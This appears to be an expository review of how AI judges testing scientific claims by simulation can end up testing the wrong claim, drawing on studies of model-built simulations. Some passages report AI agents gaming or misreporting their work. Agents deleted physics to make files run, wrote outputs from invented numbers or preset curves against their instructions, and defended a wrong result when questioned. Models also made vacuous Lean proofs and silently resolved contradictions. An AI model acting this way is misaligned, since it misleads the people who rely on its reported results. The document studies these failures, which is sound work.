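Some of the repairs were hard to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 received an equation for a customer's change that had a plus sign where there should have been a minus. It used the equation as both an assumption and the conclusion, so the proof was immediate. The judge that fixed the outer face at 70 °C made the same mistake. Another system, Kimina, received the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45) and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean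 accepted a proof.

A second experiment used simple text rules instead of GPT-5.2 to introduce the errors. The proportion of wrong steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. Cornish and colleagues think these cruder errors are easier to notice and repair. But the rules sometimes leave a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", which would also raise the proportion.

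The benchmark cannot detect semantic drift. A system that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid statement and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score, although its translations would be useless. Cornish and colleagues therefore present their results as a lower limit on unfaithfulness.

Once a claim has been translated, a simulation establishes less than a mathematical proof does. A proof of version A establishes the theorem for every compact set and every continuous function. A simulated temperature of 95 °C shows what happens in a model wall with uniform conductivity and no moisture, which a real wall matches only approximately. Even with a perfect translation and a perfect solver, any conclusion about the real wall still depends on how closely the model matches it.

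### Claims with a false premise

Suppose a claimant writes "because this wall has a conductivity of 0.1 W/m·K, its outer face stays below 60 °C", but the accompanying data list the conductivity as 3 W/m·K. No specification can match both values, so A(c) is empty. The judge can still test the reasoning and the conclusion separately.

To test the reasoning, the judge has to keep the false premise that k = 0.1. The ratio hL/k is then 2 and the outer face is at 20 + 80/3 = 47 °C, so the conclusion follows from the premise. To test the conclusion for the actual wall, the judge uses k = 3, gets 95 °C and refutes it. The full answer is that the reasoning is sound but the premise and conclusion are false. If the judge replaced 0.1 with 3 and reported only "refuted", a reader couldn't tell whether the claimant had misunderstood heat flow or copied the wrong number.

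Correcting the premise can also hide a mistake completely. If the claim is "because this wall has a conductivity of 30, its outer face stays above 60 °C", a simulation with the corrected conductivity still gives 95 °C. The verdict is then "supported", with no sign that the stated conductivity was ten times too high.

### What a failed test refutes

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued early in the twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A hypothesis H implies a prediction only when combined with other assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ. If the prediction fails, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

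*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) applies this argument to computer models. The term "auxiliary hypotheses" there covers all the extra assumptions and input values that a model needs. In the paper's examples, scientists test the model against measurements. An AI judge uses the model to test a claim, but the logic is the same. If the simulated face is at 54 °C in a strong wind, the claim that it stays above 60 °C cannot be true together with h = 40, k = 3 and the rest of the specification. A claimant could reply that the conductivity k is really 5, which would put the face at 64 °C.

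A setup that is faithful to the claim limits such replies. A claimant who supplied the value k = 3 can't blame it for the result without giving up part of the original claim. The claimant can dispute only the assumptions that the judge added, so the judge needs to list them alongside the verdict.

The numerical method is another possible source of error in a simulation. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that scientists cannot in practice separate errors in the calculation from errors in the physics, and Margaret Morrison replies that he exaggerates. Jebeile and Ardourel conclude in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* that each is right about some fields, and that formal methods of checking programs make the separation easier. If the solver is accurate, any remaining error must come from the physical assumptions.

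### Whether anyone can verify a numerical model

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean "show to be true", which takes much more than solving the equations correctly. They accept that mathematicians can prove statements within a closed system, where the symbols have fixed meanings and no outside facts matter. But a groundwater model needs the properties of rock in blocks that may be kilometres wide, and geologists usually measure those properties on much smaller samples. Information is always missing, and something outside the model can always affect the result.

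Agreement with measurements doesn't prove a model true either. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises, "if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home". Finding that person at home doesn't show that it is raining. Different models can also give the same output, and errors can cancel. Suppose a thermometer on the real wall reads 95 °C. A model with the correct values k = 3 and h = 2 gives this temperature, but so does a model with k = 6 and h = 4. The heat loss is 150 W/m² in the correct model and 300 W/m² in the other. A judge that trusted the wrong model because it matched the thermometer could reach a wrong verdict on any claim about heat loss.

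A model that matched past observations may not match future ones. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists later compared a model's forecasts with what happened, and none of the forecasts was accurate. They prefer the word "confirmation", which allows for degrees. A model gains support as it agrees with more observations of more kinds, but it never becomes certain.

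Other scientists disagreed, partly over facts and partly over terminology. Rykiel (1996) found that modellers called validation essential, impossible, achievable, or achievable only in the sense of showing that a model is wrong. Much of the conflict disappears if "verification" means only checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Oreskes and colleagues don't object to comparing a program's solution with an exact one, but they would call it "bench-marking", because it doesn't show that either solution matches nature.

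Another reply is that a model only has to be adequate for a particular purpose. The planners of a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada took this position and defined the purpose as meeting federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate.

The reply works better for an AI judge, because the claim determines how accurate the simulation must be. If the threshold is 60 °C and the simulated face is at 95 °C, the model can be wrong by 30 degrees without changing the verdict. The simulation cannot show that its own error is that small, so the judge needs separate evidence, such as measurements on similar walls.

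## How a judge comes to test a different claim

A mistake in any part of the specification can lead a judge to test a different claim from the one it was given. The location of the mistake usually determines which claims the judge wrongly supports and which it wrongly refutes.

| What changes | What happens to the test | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A term is missing from the equations | an effect disappears, or nothing holds it back | "no effect" if the term drove the effect, "too much" if it limited the effect |
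| A boundary condition has the wrong type | an input fixes the observable, or a path for heat or current closes | towards the value at the boundary that still counts |
| A value or unit is wrong | the simulation describes another material, speed or size | either way, depending on whether the observable rises or falls with the value |
| A textbook problem replaces the hard one | averages survive but details don't | often right for coarse claims, unreliable for fine ones |
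| The geometry excludes the effect | no run can show the effect | refutes "can happen", supports "never happens" |
| The observable is a different quantity | the number is correct but answers another question | either way |

### Missing terms

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of MOOSE used language models to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil as methane flows through a hot tube. The researcher used GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for the whole simulation in one prompt never produced a run that converged. Building it in six stages did, but some of the converged simulations solved the wrong equations. Chiang and He call this a "false summit" because the result looks finished and physically plausible to anyone without the knowledge to test it.

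One false summit involved the speed of growth. Methane deposits carbon only on bare copper, and hydrogen etches some of it away again. In simplified form, the covered fraction θ follows

dθ/dt = a(1 − θ) − bθ,

where a is the rate of deposition and b the rate of etching. Growth stops when the two terms balance, at θ = a/(a + b). In this reactor a is about 19 times b, so the coverage levels off at 95 per cent. Claude's first version omitted the factor (1 − θ). The balance then becomes a = bθ, which would need 19 times the available surface, so the copper simply fills up. A judge using that version would wrongly support the claim "the foil ends up completely covered".

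A later version used an inverted formula for gas density, and the coverage reached 98.5 per cent within half a second. Chiang and He estimate that this is about 200 times too fast, although their published rates imply a time scale of nearly half an hour, and so a larger error. The researcher questioned the result three times. Each time Claude defended it with arguments about the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the flow supplies material. The arguments were coherent but the simulation was wrong, so a judge's explanation of its own setup is weak evidence that the setup is right.

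Both models also left the density out of the equation for methane transport along the tube. The gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, so it expands about fourfold and speeds up. If the flow alone carries the methane, ρuY should stay constant along the tube, where ρ is the density, u the speed and Y the methane fraction. Since ρu is also constant, so is Y. The models' equation kept uY constant instead, which makes Y fall wherever the gas speeds up.

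Diffusion changes the size of this error. One version showed a dip of less than 1 per cent around the copper. Another, which suppressed the flow term to remove the dip, lost 73 per cent of the methane in the heated zone. Both results looked like a reaction using up methane, so a judge testing "the copper consumes methane" could find support for the claim even with the chemistry switched off.

### Boundary conditions of the wrong type

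The judge that fixed the wall's outer face at air temperature, and so got 20 °C instead of 95 °C, made a mistake that is easy to make. A fixed temperature needs only the number given in "air at 20 °C", while a heat-loss condition also needs the heat transfer coefficient, h.

The error is the temperature difference between the face and the air, which is 80/(1 + hL/k). It is always positive, so the simulated face is too cold. The substitution can therefore wrongly refute "stays above 60 °C" or wrongly support "stays below 60 °C", but it can't cause the opposite mistakes. The error drops below one degree once h exceeds about 2,400 W/m²K, which fast-flowing water can reach. So the same line in the input file is a good approximation for a water-cooled wall, but its error for this wall is 75 degrees.

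The opposite mistake is to close a path that should be open. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, demonstrates it with a voltage divider, a circuit that splits a voltage across two resistors in series. A 5-volt supply feeds the first resistor, the second connects to ground, and the observable is the voltage at the point between them. With two equal resistors R, the current is 5/(2R), so each resistor takes up half the voltage and the reading is 2.50 volts. If the far end of the second resistor connects to nothing, no current flows, so the first resistor takes up no voltage and the reading is 5.00 volts. The circuit simulator ngspice gives both answers without an error or a warning.

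The same arithmetic applies to the wall, with L/k and 1/h as the two resistances. An outer face that loses no heat corresponds to the disconnected resistor, and the face settles at the full 100 °C. A face fixed at air temperature corresponds to a short circuit across the second resistor.

Language models make this mistake. Hedayati Pirouzan had GPT-4o mini design 150 circuits and tested each with a structural check and ngspice. Sixteen failed the structural check but ran in ngspice without a warning, and 12 of these contained exactly the requested components but had one terminal unconnected. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the problem almost disappeared with a stronger one. Another seven of the 150 circuits passed the structural check but failed in ngspice, so neither check can replace the other.

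### Wrong values and units

The longest-lasting error in Chiang and He's study was the gas's inlet speed, which GPT set to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The flow-meter reading is for gas at atmospheric pressure, but the same gas takes up about 950 times the volume at the reactor's much lower pressure. Dividing the flow rate, corrected for pressure, by the tube's cross-sectional area gives 3.45 metres per second at room temperature. The same calculation gives 14.6 at the furnace's temperature, so GPT may have used the wrong temperature, though Chiang and He don't identify a cause.

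The check at that stage was whether gas in the middle of the tube moved at twice the inlet speed. This is true for any inlet speed, so the wrong value passed. It remained through 13 more prompts and into the final stage, after the chemistry had been added. Chiang and He call this "silent drift", in which an unverified value passes from one stage to the next because nothing requires anyone to recheck it. Gas at four times the right speed spends a quarter of the right time over the copper, so a judge would tend to underestimate how much methane reacts.

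Units cause similar trouble in molecular simulations. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested eight models on writing input scripts for LAMMPS, a program that calculates the motion of atoms. Each model wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks, 240 in all.

| Task | Scripts fully correct as written |
|---|---|
| Hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and pressure | 58 of 80 |
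| Heat a nickel crystal until it melts | 23 of 80 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s | 1 of 80 |

Experts checked the results for the five older models. For the three newest, the counts come from an automated check that no expert had confirmed.

Many scripts contained a placeholder instead of the material's actual value. For example, several models set the lattice constant, the length of a crystal's repeating unit, to 1 ångström. Aluminium's is 4.05 ångströms, so a value of 1 packs the atoms 66 times too densely. The resulting pressure would be so extreme that anyone who looked at it should notice.

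In the impact task, models often entered the projectile's speed as 2000. LAMMPS was using ångströms per picosecond, each equal to 100 metres per second, so the projectile would travel at 200 km/s instead of 2 km/s and have 10,000 times the intended energy. A judge using that script would probably support any claim that the target breaks apart.

Smaller errors are harder to see. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tool that checked its script's syntax and ran the first few steps. The model applied niobium's lattice constant of 3.3 ångströms one time too many, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed every automated stage, but a human expert found the mistake.

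### A textbook problem in place of the hard one

Some substitutions replace the whole theory. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write programs that reproduce the numbers in 30 published physics papers. Experts at Peking University had reproduced each result first. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 per cent for understanding the method, 43 per cent for correct code and 21 per cent for accurate data. None of the six agents scored above 90 per cent on every measure in any task.

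One task was to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei with the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations. In these equations, each proton and neutron moves in a field that all the others create. The program starts from an initial estimate of the field, calculates the particles' motion, works out the new field and repeats until the old and new fields agree. The agent instead solved a Schrödinger equation for single particles in a fixed field, which is closer to a student exercise.

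The simplified program reproduced the nuclei's total binding energies and radii reasonably well, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million. A judge using this program could give correct verdicts on claims about the size of a nucleus but unreliable ones on claims about its energy levels. If the judge checked the program by comparing the calculated radii with known values, it could wrongly conclude that the program was sound.

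Agents can also combine pieces of two theories. In a task on quarks, the original paper described its particles by their mass, but the agent switched to a newer formulation that uses a parameter written κ. The paper used the letter k for the strength of the force that binds quarks together. The agent misread this k as κ and used the value of k for κ.

A program can avoid making such replacements. Hedayati Pirouzan's system translates near-synonyms for components, but it doesn't turn a relay into a plain switch. A relay contains a coil that operates its switch, so the simplified circuit would run but wouldn't be the one the user requested. When GPT-4o mini specified a relay, which the system didn't support, the system reported an error. A judge whose simulator lacks a required component should likewise answer "undetermined".

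### A geometry that excludes the effect

Engineers often simulate only one half of a symmetrical object, which roughly halves the computation. Suppose the claim is "a cylinder 1 cm across sheds vortices in water flowing at 1 cm per second", meaning that eddies break away from alternate sides of the cylinder.

Whether the cylinder sheds eddies depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, where U is the flow speed, D the diameter and ν the fluid's kinematic viscosity. For water, ν is about 10⁻⁶ m²/s, so Re = 0.01 × 0.01/10⁻⁶ = 100. C. P. Jackson calculated in the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* in 1987 that shedding from a circular cylinder begins at a Reynolds number of about 46, and laboratory experiments give similar values. The claim is therefore true, and a pair of eddies should leave the cylinder about every six seconds.

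Now suppose the judge simulates only the upper half and makes the centreline a symmetry plane. If u is the velocity along the flow and v the velocity across it, the conditions on that plane are

v = 0 and ∂u/∂y = 0.

The first stops water from crossing the plane, and the second lets it slide along the plane without friction. Any solution for the upper half, combined with its mirror image, gives a flow that is symmetric about the centreline at every moment. Shedding requires one side to release an eddy while the other does not, with water crossing the centreline, so no solution on the half domain can include it at any Reynolds number.

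The simulation shows two steady eddies behind the cylinder, and the judge reports "refuted". A finer mesh only gives a more accurate picture of the same steady flow. Measuring the sideways force doesn't help either, since the force on the upper half and the force on its mirror image cancel exactly. Trying the method first on a slower flow, at a Reynolds number of 30, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the real flow is also steady there and the half domain gives the right answer.

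Simulating the full domain makes shedding possible, but it may not appear in a short run. If the starting flow and the mesh are perfectly symmetrical, the eddies can take a long time to begin alternating. The judge should therefore add a small disturbance at the start and run the simulation long enough for them to do so.

Chiang and He found two mistakes of the same kind. Some early versions of the reactor model assumed symmetry around the tube's axis. That geometry could not include the copper foil, which lies to one side of the axis, so the researcher had to rebuild the model in the last stage. GPT also left the foil out of one version. Nobody noticed in the first three stages, where the foil made no difference, but in the fourth the gas did not split into two fast streams as it should have with the foil in place. Holbrook and colleagues found an impact script that left the target out of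 the simulated region, so a projectile could never hit it.

### A different observable

A judge can get the physics right and still measure the wrong thing. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked a model to prepare a measurement of how fast lithium ions diffuse through a battery's liquid electrolyte. The standard method averages the squares of the ions' distances from their starting points, then divides by six times the elapsed time to get the diffusion coefficient.

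LAMMPS has an option that subtracts the movement of the centre of mass before taking the average. It uses the centre of mass of the selected atoms, here the lithium ions, not of the whole liquid. The model switched it on, perhaps because its instructions mentioned removing the overall momentum of the system. If N ions move independently, the subtraction lowers the calculated diffusion rate by a fraction 1/N, or 5 per cent for 20 ions. If the ions tend to drift together, it lowers the rate further. A judge could therefore wrongly refute a claim that the ions diffuse faster than some threshold.

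GPT-5 mini wrote the scripts and could search the LAMMPS manual, but only 1 of its 100 scripts passed, and every failed script misused this option. When a stronger model marked the relevant passages in the manual, 66 per cent passed. In a second task, on heat conduction, the most common mistake was leaving out an option needed to calculate heat flow. A reviewing model often caught that mistake by comparing the script with the manual, and the pass rate rose from 72 to 95 per cent.

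### Which errors a judge would notice

Besides silent errors, Park and colleagues describe benign errors, which hardly affect the result, and loud errors, which crash the simulation or produce absurd output. The same kind of error can fall into any of these classes depending on its size, and moderate errors are often the most dangerous. If a user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds, a step of 1 only wastes computing time, a step of 3 distorts the physics without warning, and a step of 10 crashes the run.

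Park and colleagues ran their full system 30 times on the lithium problem. It made no errors in 22 runs, benign errors in four and silent errors in four. A single agent with the same instructions and tools completed 17 runs acceptably, made a loud error in one and made silent errors in 12, although they didn't try to get the best performance from it. In four of the full system's runs, the simulation was too short for a reliable answer. The experts counted this error as benign in the three runs whose reports mentioned it and as silent in the fourth, whose report didn't.

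*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) reports that silent errors made up an even larger share of failures. Discrete-event simulation treats a factory as a series of events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built factory models from short descriptions. They attempted each of 18 tasks three times in every condition. A factory model was valid if its output rates and machine use were within 5 per cent of a reference model's, and its queues and waiting times within 15 per cent.

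Of 243 attempts, 207 were valid, six ran out of their token allowance, and the other 30 ended in silent errors. An automatic gate tested whether each model could be built and complete a short run without stalling, but it stopped none of these 30.

| Silent error | Attempts |
|---|---|
| counting an operator as busy during breaks | 15 |
| doubling a demand that had already doubled | 9 |
| using the wrong unit of time | 3 |
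| adding a priority rule that the description didn't contain | 2 |
| handling parts with a forklift in a different way from the description | 1 |

The operator mistake left the factory's output unchanged but raised the operator's busy time from 88 to 94 per cent, so a judge would wrongly support the claim that the operator is busy more than 90 per cent of the time. In two of the three unit errors, the agent read minutes as hours. A judge would still have identified the best arrangement of the production line, but would have reported its output as 60 times too low.

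The task descriptions are partly responsible for the mistakes. One says "demand has doubled", but the supplied model already included the doubling. All nine attempts doubled it again, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira themselves call that description ambiguous. The operator mistake may also come from a vague observable. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the same factory as ordinary program code, its instructions defined "busy" as working on a part, and all three attempts were valid. Three attempts are few, and the two conditions differed in other ways, but such a definition takes the judge only one sentence to write.

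Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves, such as whether parts vanish or someone works at a stopped station. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors, but also 21 of the 207 valid models. Fifteen of the 16 were the operator mistake, which a single check caught every time. The other was flagged by coincidence, when a short test run triggered a check unrelated to units. The researchers already knew how the agents had failed when they wrote the checks, so the checks would probably do worse on unfamiliar mistakes. The errors they missed were in models that are internally consistent but answer a different question.

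In a further test, the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate rejected four, the behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference models exposed 32. An AI judge rarely has a reference model, because a trusted model of the same system would usually have settled the claim already.

Human experts make silent errors too. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had agents rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. In the published model, the workshop took 4.84 working days per foundation, under its target of five. In three models that the agents wrote as program code, it took about 6 per cent longer. The researchers traced the difference to an error in the published model, which reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building. When the model used the right crane, the time rose to 4.98 days, and the workshop met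 its target in only about half of the simulated runs.

### Why repairs may favour easier problems

A language model can clear an error message by deleting the block that caused it, and several studies report this and similar shortcuts. Song and colleagues describe an input file for a solid under load that referred to a stiffness it never defined. The model should have defined the stiffness, but it deleted the stress terms instead, and the file then ran without any physics in it. The file's score for matching the intended equations, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.61 to 0. In another file, which combined several kinds of physics, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.41.

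Qiu and colleagues found that after errors or failures to converge, some agents wrote result files from simplified formulas or invented numbers, although their instructions prohibited this. One agent built most of a simulation of many interacting quantum particles, then made its figures from exponential curves chosen in advance. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), which studies language models that set up simulations, also lists removing a requested feature as a danger of unrestricted repair.

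Repair may favour easier problems in general. This is still a conjecture, but there is a plausible reason for it. Suppose that at each error the model is equally likely to delete the faulty part or to try to correct it. Deletion always clears the error, a correction works half the time, and after a failed correction the model chooses again. On each try, the error has a 1/2 chance of being cleared by deletion and a 1/4 chance of being cleared by correction, so two thirds of errors end in deletion even though the model has no preference for it. These probabilities are invented, but the same bias arises whenever deletion is the more reliable way to make a file run. A complicated simulation also goes through more rounds of repair, because MOOSE usually reports only the first failure, and each round is another chance to delete something.

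The nuclear-structure case fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Qiu and colleagues don't report whether the agent tried the full equations and gave up or chose the simple ones from the start. The agent may have written the version it had seen most often in training.

Repair can also work well. Hedayati Pirouzan compared 45 circuits before and after a model repaired them using messages that named the structural fault. The number with a valid structure rose from 18 to 38, while the number containing the requested components rose only from 30 to 32. The repairs therefore mostly improved structure, without making the circuits match the request less well overall. In the welding workshop, each agent found and fixed two to five real faults in its own model.

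Deletions, if they are common, would bias verdicts toward "no effect", because removing part of the physics usually removes an effect. A judge that has repaired its input several times therefore has more reason to doubt "X has no effect on Y" than "X changes Y". It can compare the final input with its first attempt and look for anything that was removed.

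## Details the claim leaves out and defaults that fill them

A repair can delete a detail that the claimant supplied, but many details were never in the claim. A claim is usually one sentence, while even a small simulation needs dozens of values and modelling choices. The missing ones have to be filled in before the solver can run, and how they are filled in determines whether a reader can check them afterwards.

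### Four ways to fill a gap

Suppose a claimant writes that the outer face of the heated wall stays above 60 °C in air at 20 °C, but doesn't give the heat transfer coefficient h. The judge can ask for h, assume a value and record the assumption, or assume a value without saying so. It may also never notice the gap, because the software has a default, a value or model that applies when the user enters none.

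| How h gets its value | Outer face in the input file | Record | Simulated face |
|---|---|---|---|
| the judge asks | h = 2 | "Claimant's answer: still air" | 95 °C |
| the judge assumes and records | h = 10 | "Not stated; 10 assumed for a light breeze" | 80 °C |
| the judge assumes silently | h = 10 | none | 80 °C |
| the software has a default | no entry | none | 100 °C |

The verdict is "supported" in every row, but only asking and recording let someone audit the decision. A reader who knows that the wall stands on a windy coast can object to the light breeze and rerun the test with h = 40, which gives 54 °C. After a silent assumption, the reader finds h = 10 in the file but can't tell whether the claimant or the judge supplied it without comparing every number with the original claim. A default leaves no number in the file, so the reader has to notice that a line is missing and know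 that a finite-element program then treats the face as a perfect insulator.

An assistant can ask its user about a missing detail and rely on the answer, because the user decides what the task is. A judge has to be more careful with a claimant's answer, because the claimant may want the claim to be confirmed, and "still air" is the answer that makes it hold. The judge should therefore add the answer to the claim and report a verdict on the narrower version, "in still air, the outer face stays above 60 °C".

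### One reservoir described three times

A default can go unnoticed even when the user asks for every assumption. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with JutulGPT, an agent that builds models for JutulDarcy, which simulates fluid flow through underground rock. The experiments used GPT-5.2 as the language model.

The user requested a block of rock measuring 1,000 by 1,000 by 50 metres, with three layers bent into a dome and divided into 300,000 grid cells. Four wells at the corners inject water, which pushes oil towards three wells inside the block. Over ten years, the injected water should equal one pore volume, the total volume of empty space in the rock. The user told the agent to consult them on important decisions and state all its assumptions.

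The agent asked about the porosity (the fraction of the rock that is empty), the viscosities and densities of the fluids, the initial state, the details of the wells and the height of the dome. It proposed a value for each and gave a reason. The user rejected a constant porosity and asked for random variation instead. After several repairs, the simulation covered the full ten years.

The agent then wrote three descriptions of the finished model. Lie and colleagues gave each description to a new agent, which had to rebuild the model from that text without the original code or human help. All three rebuilt models ran and produced plausible flow.

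| Description | Differences in the rebuilt model |
|---|---|
| a "reproduction prompt" with formulas, values and a random seed, intended to restore the exact model | rock properties of individual cells |
| a technical report with equations and values, but no instructions for a particular program | fluids that don't compress; rock properties of individual cells; solver settings |
| a paragraph in the style of a journal article | fluids that don't compress; positions of the three inner wells; shape of the dome and layers, and so the pore volume; rock properties of individual cells; solver settings |

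The reproduction prompt failed to restore the exact rock even though both agents used the seed 12345. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws, but not how the program uses them. The original code drew the permeability (how easily fluid passes through the rock) of every cell in a layer, then the porosity of every cell. The new code drew a permeability and a porosity for each cell in turn, so the second number in the sequence was a permeability in the original model and a porosity in the new one.

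This hardly matters for a claim about the overall advance of the water, because the cells vary independently and their differences average out. It could matter for a claim about one well. It would also matter more in rock whose permeable cells form connected channels, since a different draw would move the channels.

The technical report led to a larger change. It didn't include a relation between density and pressure, so the new agent chose constant densities. The original model had a compressible fluid, in which density follows

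ρ = ρ₀ exp[c(p − p₀)],

where ρ₀ is the density at a reference pressure p₀ and c is the compressibility. The densities applied at the surface, at 1 bar, but the simulated reservoir was at about 90 bar. According to Lie and colleagues, the oil in the original model compressed enough to bring its density much closer to the water's. Gravity then separated the two fluids only weakly, and the water advanced in a patchy, mixed pattern. With constant densities, the heavier water sank quickly beneath the oil and ran along the bottom layer, which was also the most permeable. A judge testing "the injected water travels mainly along the bottom" could support the claim with one model and refute it with the other.

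The default may not have been realistic either. The paper gives no value for the oil's compressibility, but ordinary crude oil becomes only about 1 or 2 per cent denser between 1 and 90 bar. For oil of 800 kg/m³ and water of 1,000 kg/m³, that would leave a density difference of more than 180 kg/m³. Either the default oil was much more compressible than most real oil, or something else contributed to the contrast between the two flow patterns. Lie and colleagues expect that deleting the two lines of code that set constant densities would restore the original behaviour, but they don't report a run that confirms it.

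The journal-style paragraph described the fluids as having "constant densities", which was false of the original model. The agent that rebuilt the model with constant densities was following the text correctly. The default had caused this error as well as the gap in the other description.

The paragraph also left the shape of the dome open, apart from an uplift of 30 metres at the top. In the original, the uplift followed a bell-shaped curve with a width parameter of 400 metres, and the base stayed flat. That dome adds about 19 million cubic metres to a flat block of 50 million. With a width parameter of 300 metres, it would add only 14 million. The choice changes how much oil the rock holds and how much water makes up "one pore volume", so two judges could inject different amounts of water and both follow the claim exactly.

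Each description went to only one agent, so the experiment shows that such differences occur but not how often. Human modellers have the same difficulty, as seen in a comparison of 18 teams simulating carbon storage.

### Why the assumption log missed the default

An assumption log is a list of the choices an agent makes when its instructions leave something open. JutulGPT adds an entry when it picks a value, resolves an ambiguity or receives an answer from the user. In the reservoir model, the agent wrote code that used the simulator's standard density model without considering compressibility. Because the agent had not made a deliberate choice, neither the log nor the technical report it wrote afterwards mentioned this assumption.

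Running the simulation couldn't reveal the problem either. JutulDarcy completes a run only if it conserves mass within a set tolerance and its equations converge, and Lie and colleagues treat a completed run as evidence of physical validity. But a run can meet both conditions whether the fluid is modeled as compressible or incompressible.

In a simpler example, the same agent had set compressibility explicitly. The user wanted two simulations of water displacing oil across a square, and the agent's code set the compressibility of both fluids to 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal. The first version passed a syntax check but failed when it ran because the agent had called the density function incorrectly. The agent corrected the call and kept the values. So whether a choice is visible can depend on which function the agent happens to use.

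Lie and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a checklist of everything a simulation leaves to defaults, then either log each item or ask the user to confirm it. For the reservoir, one entry would have been "density model: compressible, not chosen by anyone". Such a list is hard to write for JutulDarcy, because a function's behaviour can depend on the combination of inputs it receives, and the documentation doesn't always describe every combination. The list could also become very long, and a user asked to confirm 200 defaults may approve them all without thinking. The judge would therefore need to put the defaults that affect the observable first.

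With the saved code and the exact version of the software, anyone who reruns the files will get the same compressible oil, because the same default will apply. But they won't learn from the rerun that the oil's compressibility was open to choice.

### How often language models ask

SciConvBench, the benchmark that supplied the earlier list of a task's nine parts, measures whether language models ask about missing details before they settle on a specification. Somasekharan and colleagues began with complete tasks in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. They removed necessary information from some and inserted contradictions into others, with up to ten faults per task. Experts who hadn't written the altered tasks reviewed them. The benchmark has 1,142 cases, 570 with missing information and 572 with contradictions.

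The model under test receives the faulty request. It can ask one question per turn and has at most 11 turns, including the one for its final specification. Another language model plays the user and answers only from the complete task, which the model under test can't see. If the complete task doesn't contain the answer, the simulated user tells the model to make a reasonable assumption.

A third language model then grades the conversation by checking whether the final specification resolves every planted fault, whether the model being tested raised every fault with the user, and whether the specification preserves the task the user wanted. Each check gives a rate.

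- The final resolution rate counts correct specifications, however the model reached them.
- The conversation-grounded rate counts only those in which the model also raised every fault.
- The silent rate counts those that are correct although the model didn't raise every fault.

In the earlier dialogue about the heated slab, the request called the problem steady but gave an equation with a term for change over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro silently resolved the contradiction by dropping that term. But when a request for a mechanical simulation gave one load direction in the description and another in the input file, the same model asked which was right.

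The table gives the best conversation-grounded rate in each domain among five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Domain | Missing information | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5% (GPT-5.2) | 65.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Solid mechanics | 43.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Materials science | 66.2% (GPT-5.2) | 61.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
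| Partial differential equations | 72.1% (GPT-5.2) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The paper's abstract gives 52.7 per cent as the best result on missing information in fluid mechanics, which appears to be a mistake. In the discussion, 52.7 per cent is GPT-5.2's overall rate for missing information, and the best rate in fluid mechanics is 29.8 per cent, close to the 28.5 per cent in the detailed results. The lower figures must be correct, because no model got more than 49.7 per cent of the fluid cases right by any route.

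Contradictions were easier than missing information in most domains, probably because both conflicting statements are in the request, whereas a model has to know the subject to notice an omission. But models also resolved contradictions silently more often. On average, the final rate exceeded the grounded rate by 8.2 percentage points for missing information and 14.7 for contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 31.5 per cent of the contradictory tasks on partial differential equations without ever raising the conflict with the user.

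These gaps understate how often the models made silent assumptions, because the silent rate counts an assumption only if it matches the hidden reference. Silent wrong guesses are a more serious problem for a judge than missing values, but the benchmark counts both as failures without separating them.

Some parts of a specification were much harder to settle by asking. The ranges below are across the five models, with each missing detail counted separately.

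| Missing detail | Resolved after the model asked |
|---|---|
| numerical methods and solver settings | 6–19% |
| material and physical properties | 24–45% |
| governing physics | 24–54% |
| boundary and initial conditions | 31–50% |
| units and magnitudes | 36–61% |
| geometry | 41–55% |

Numerical settings matter less when the solver is accurate, but material properties and governing physics matter a great deal. The oil's compressibility falls into both of these categories. Somasekharan and colleagues single out governing physics as a weak point, though all five models did worse on material properties, some slightly and others clearly.

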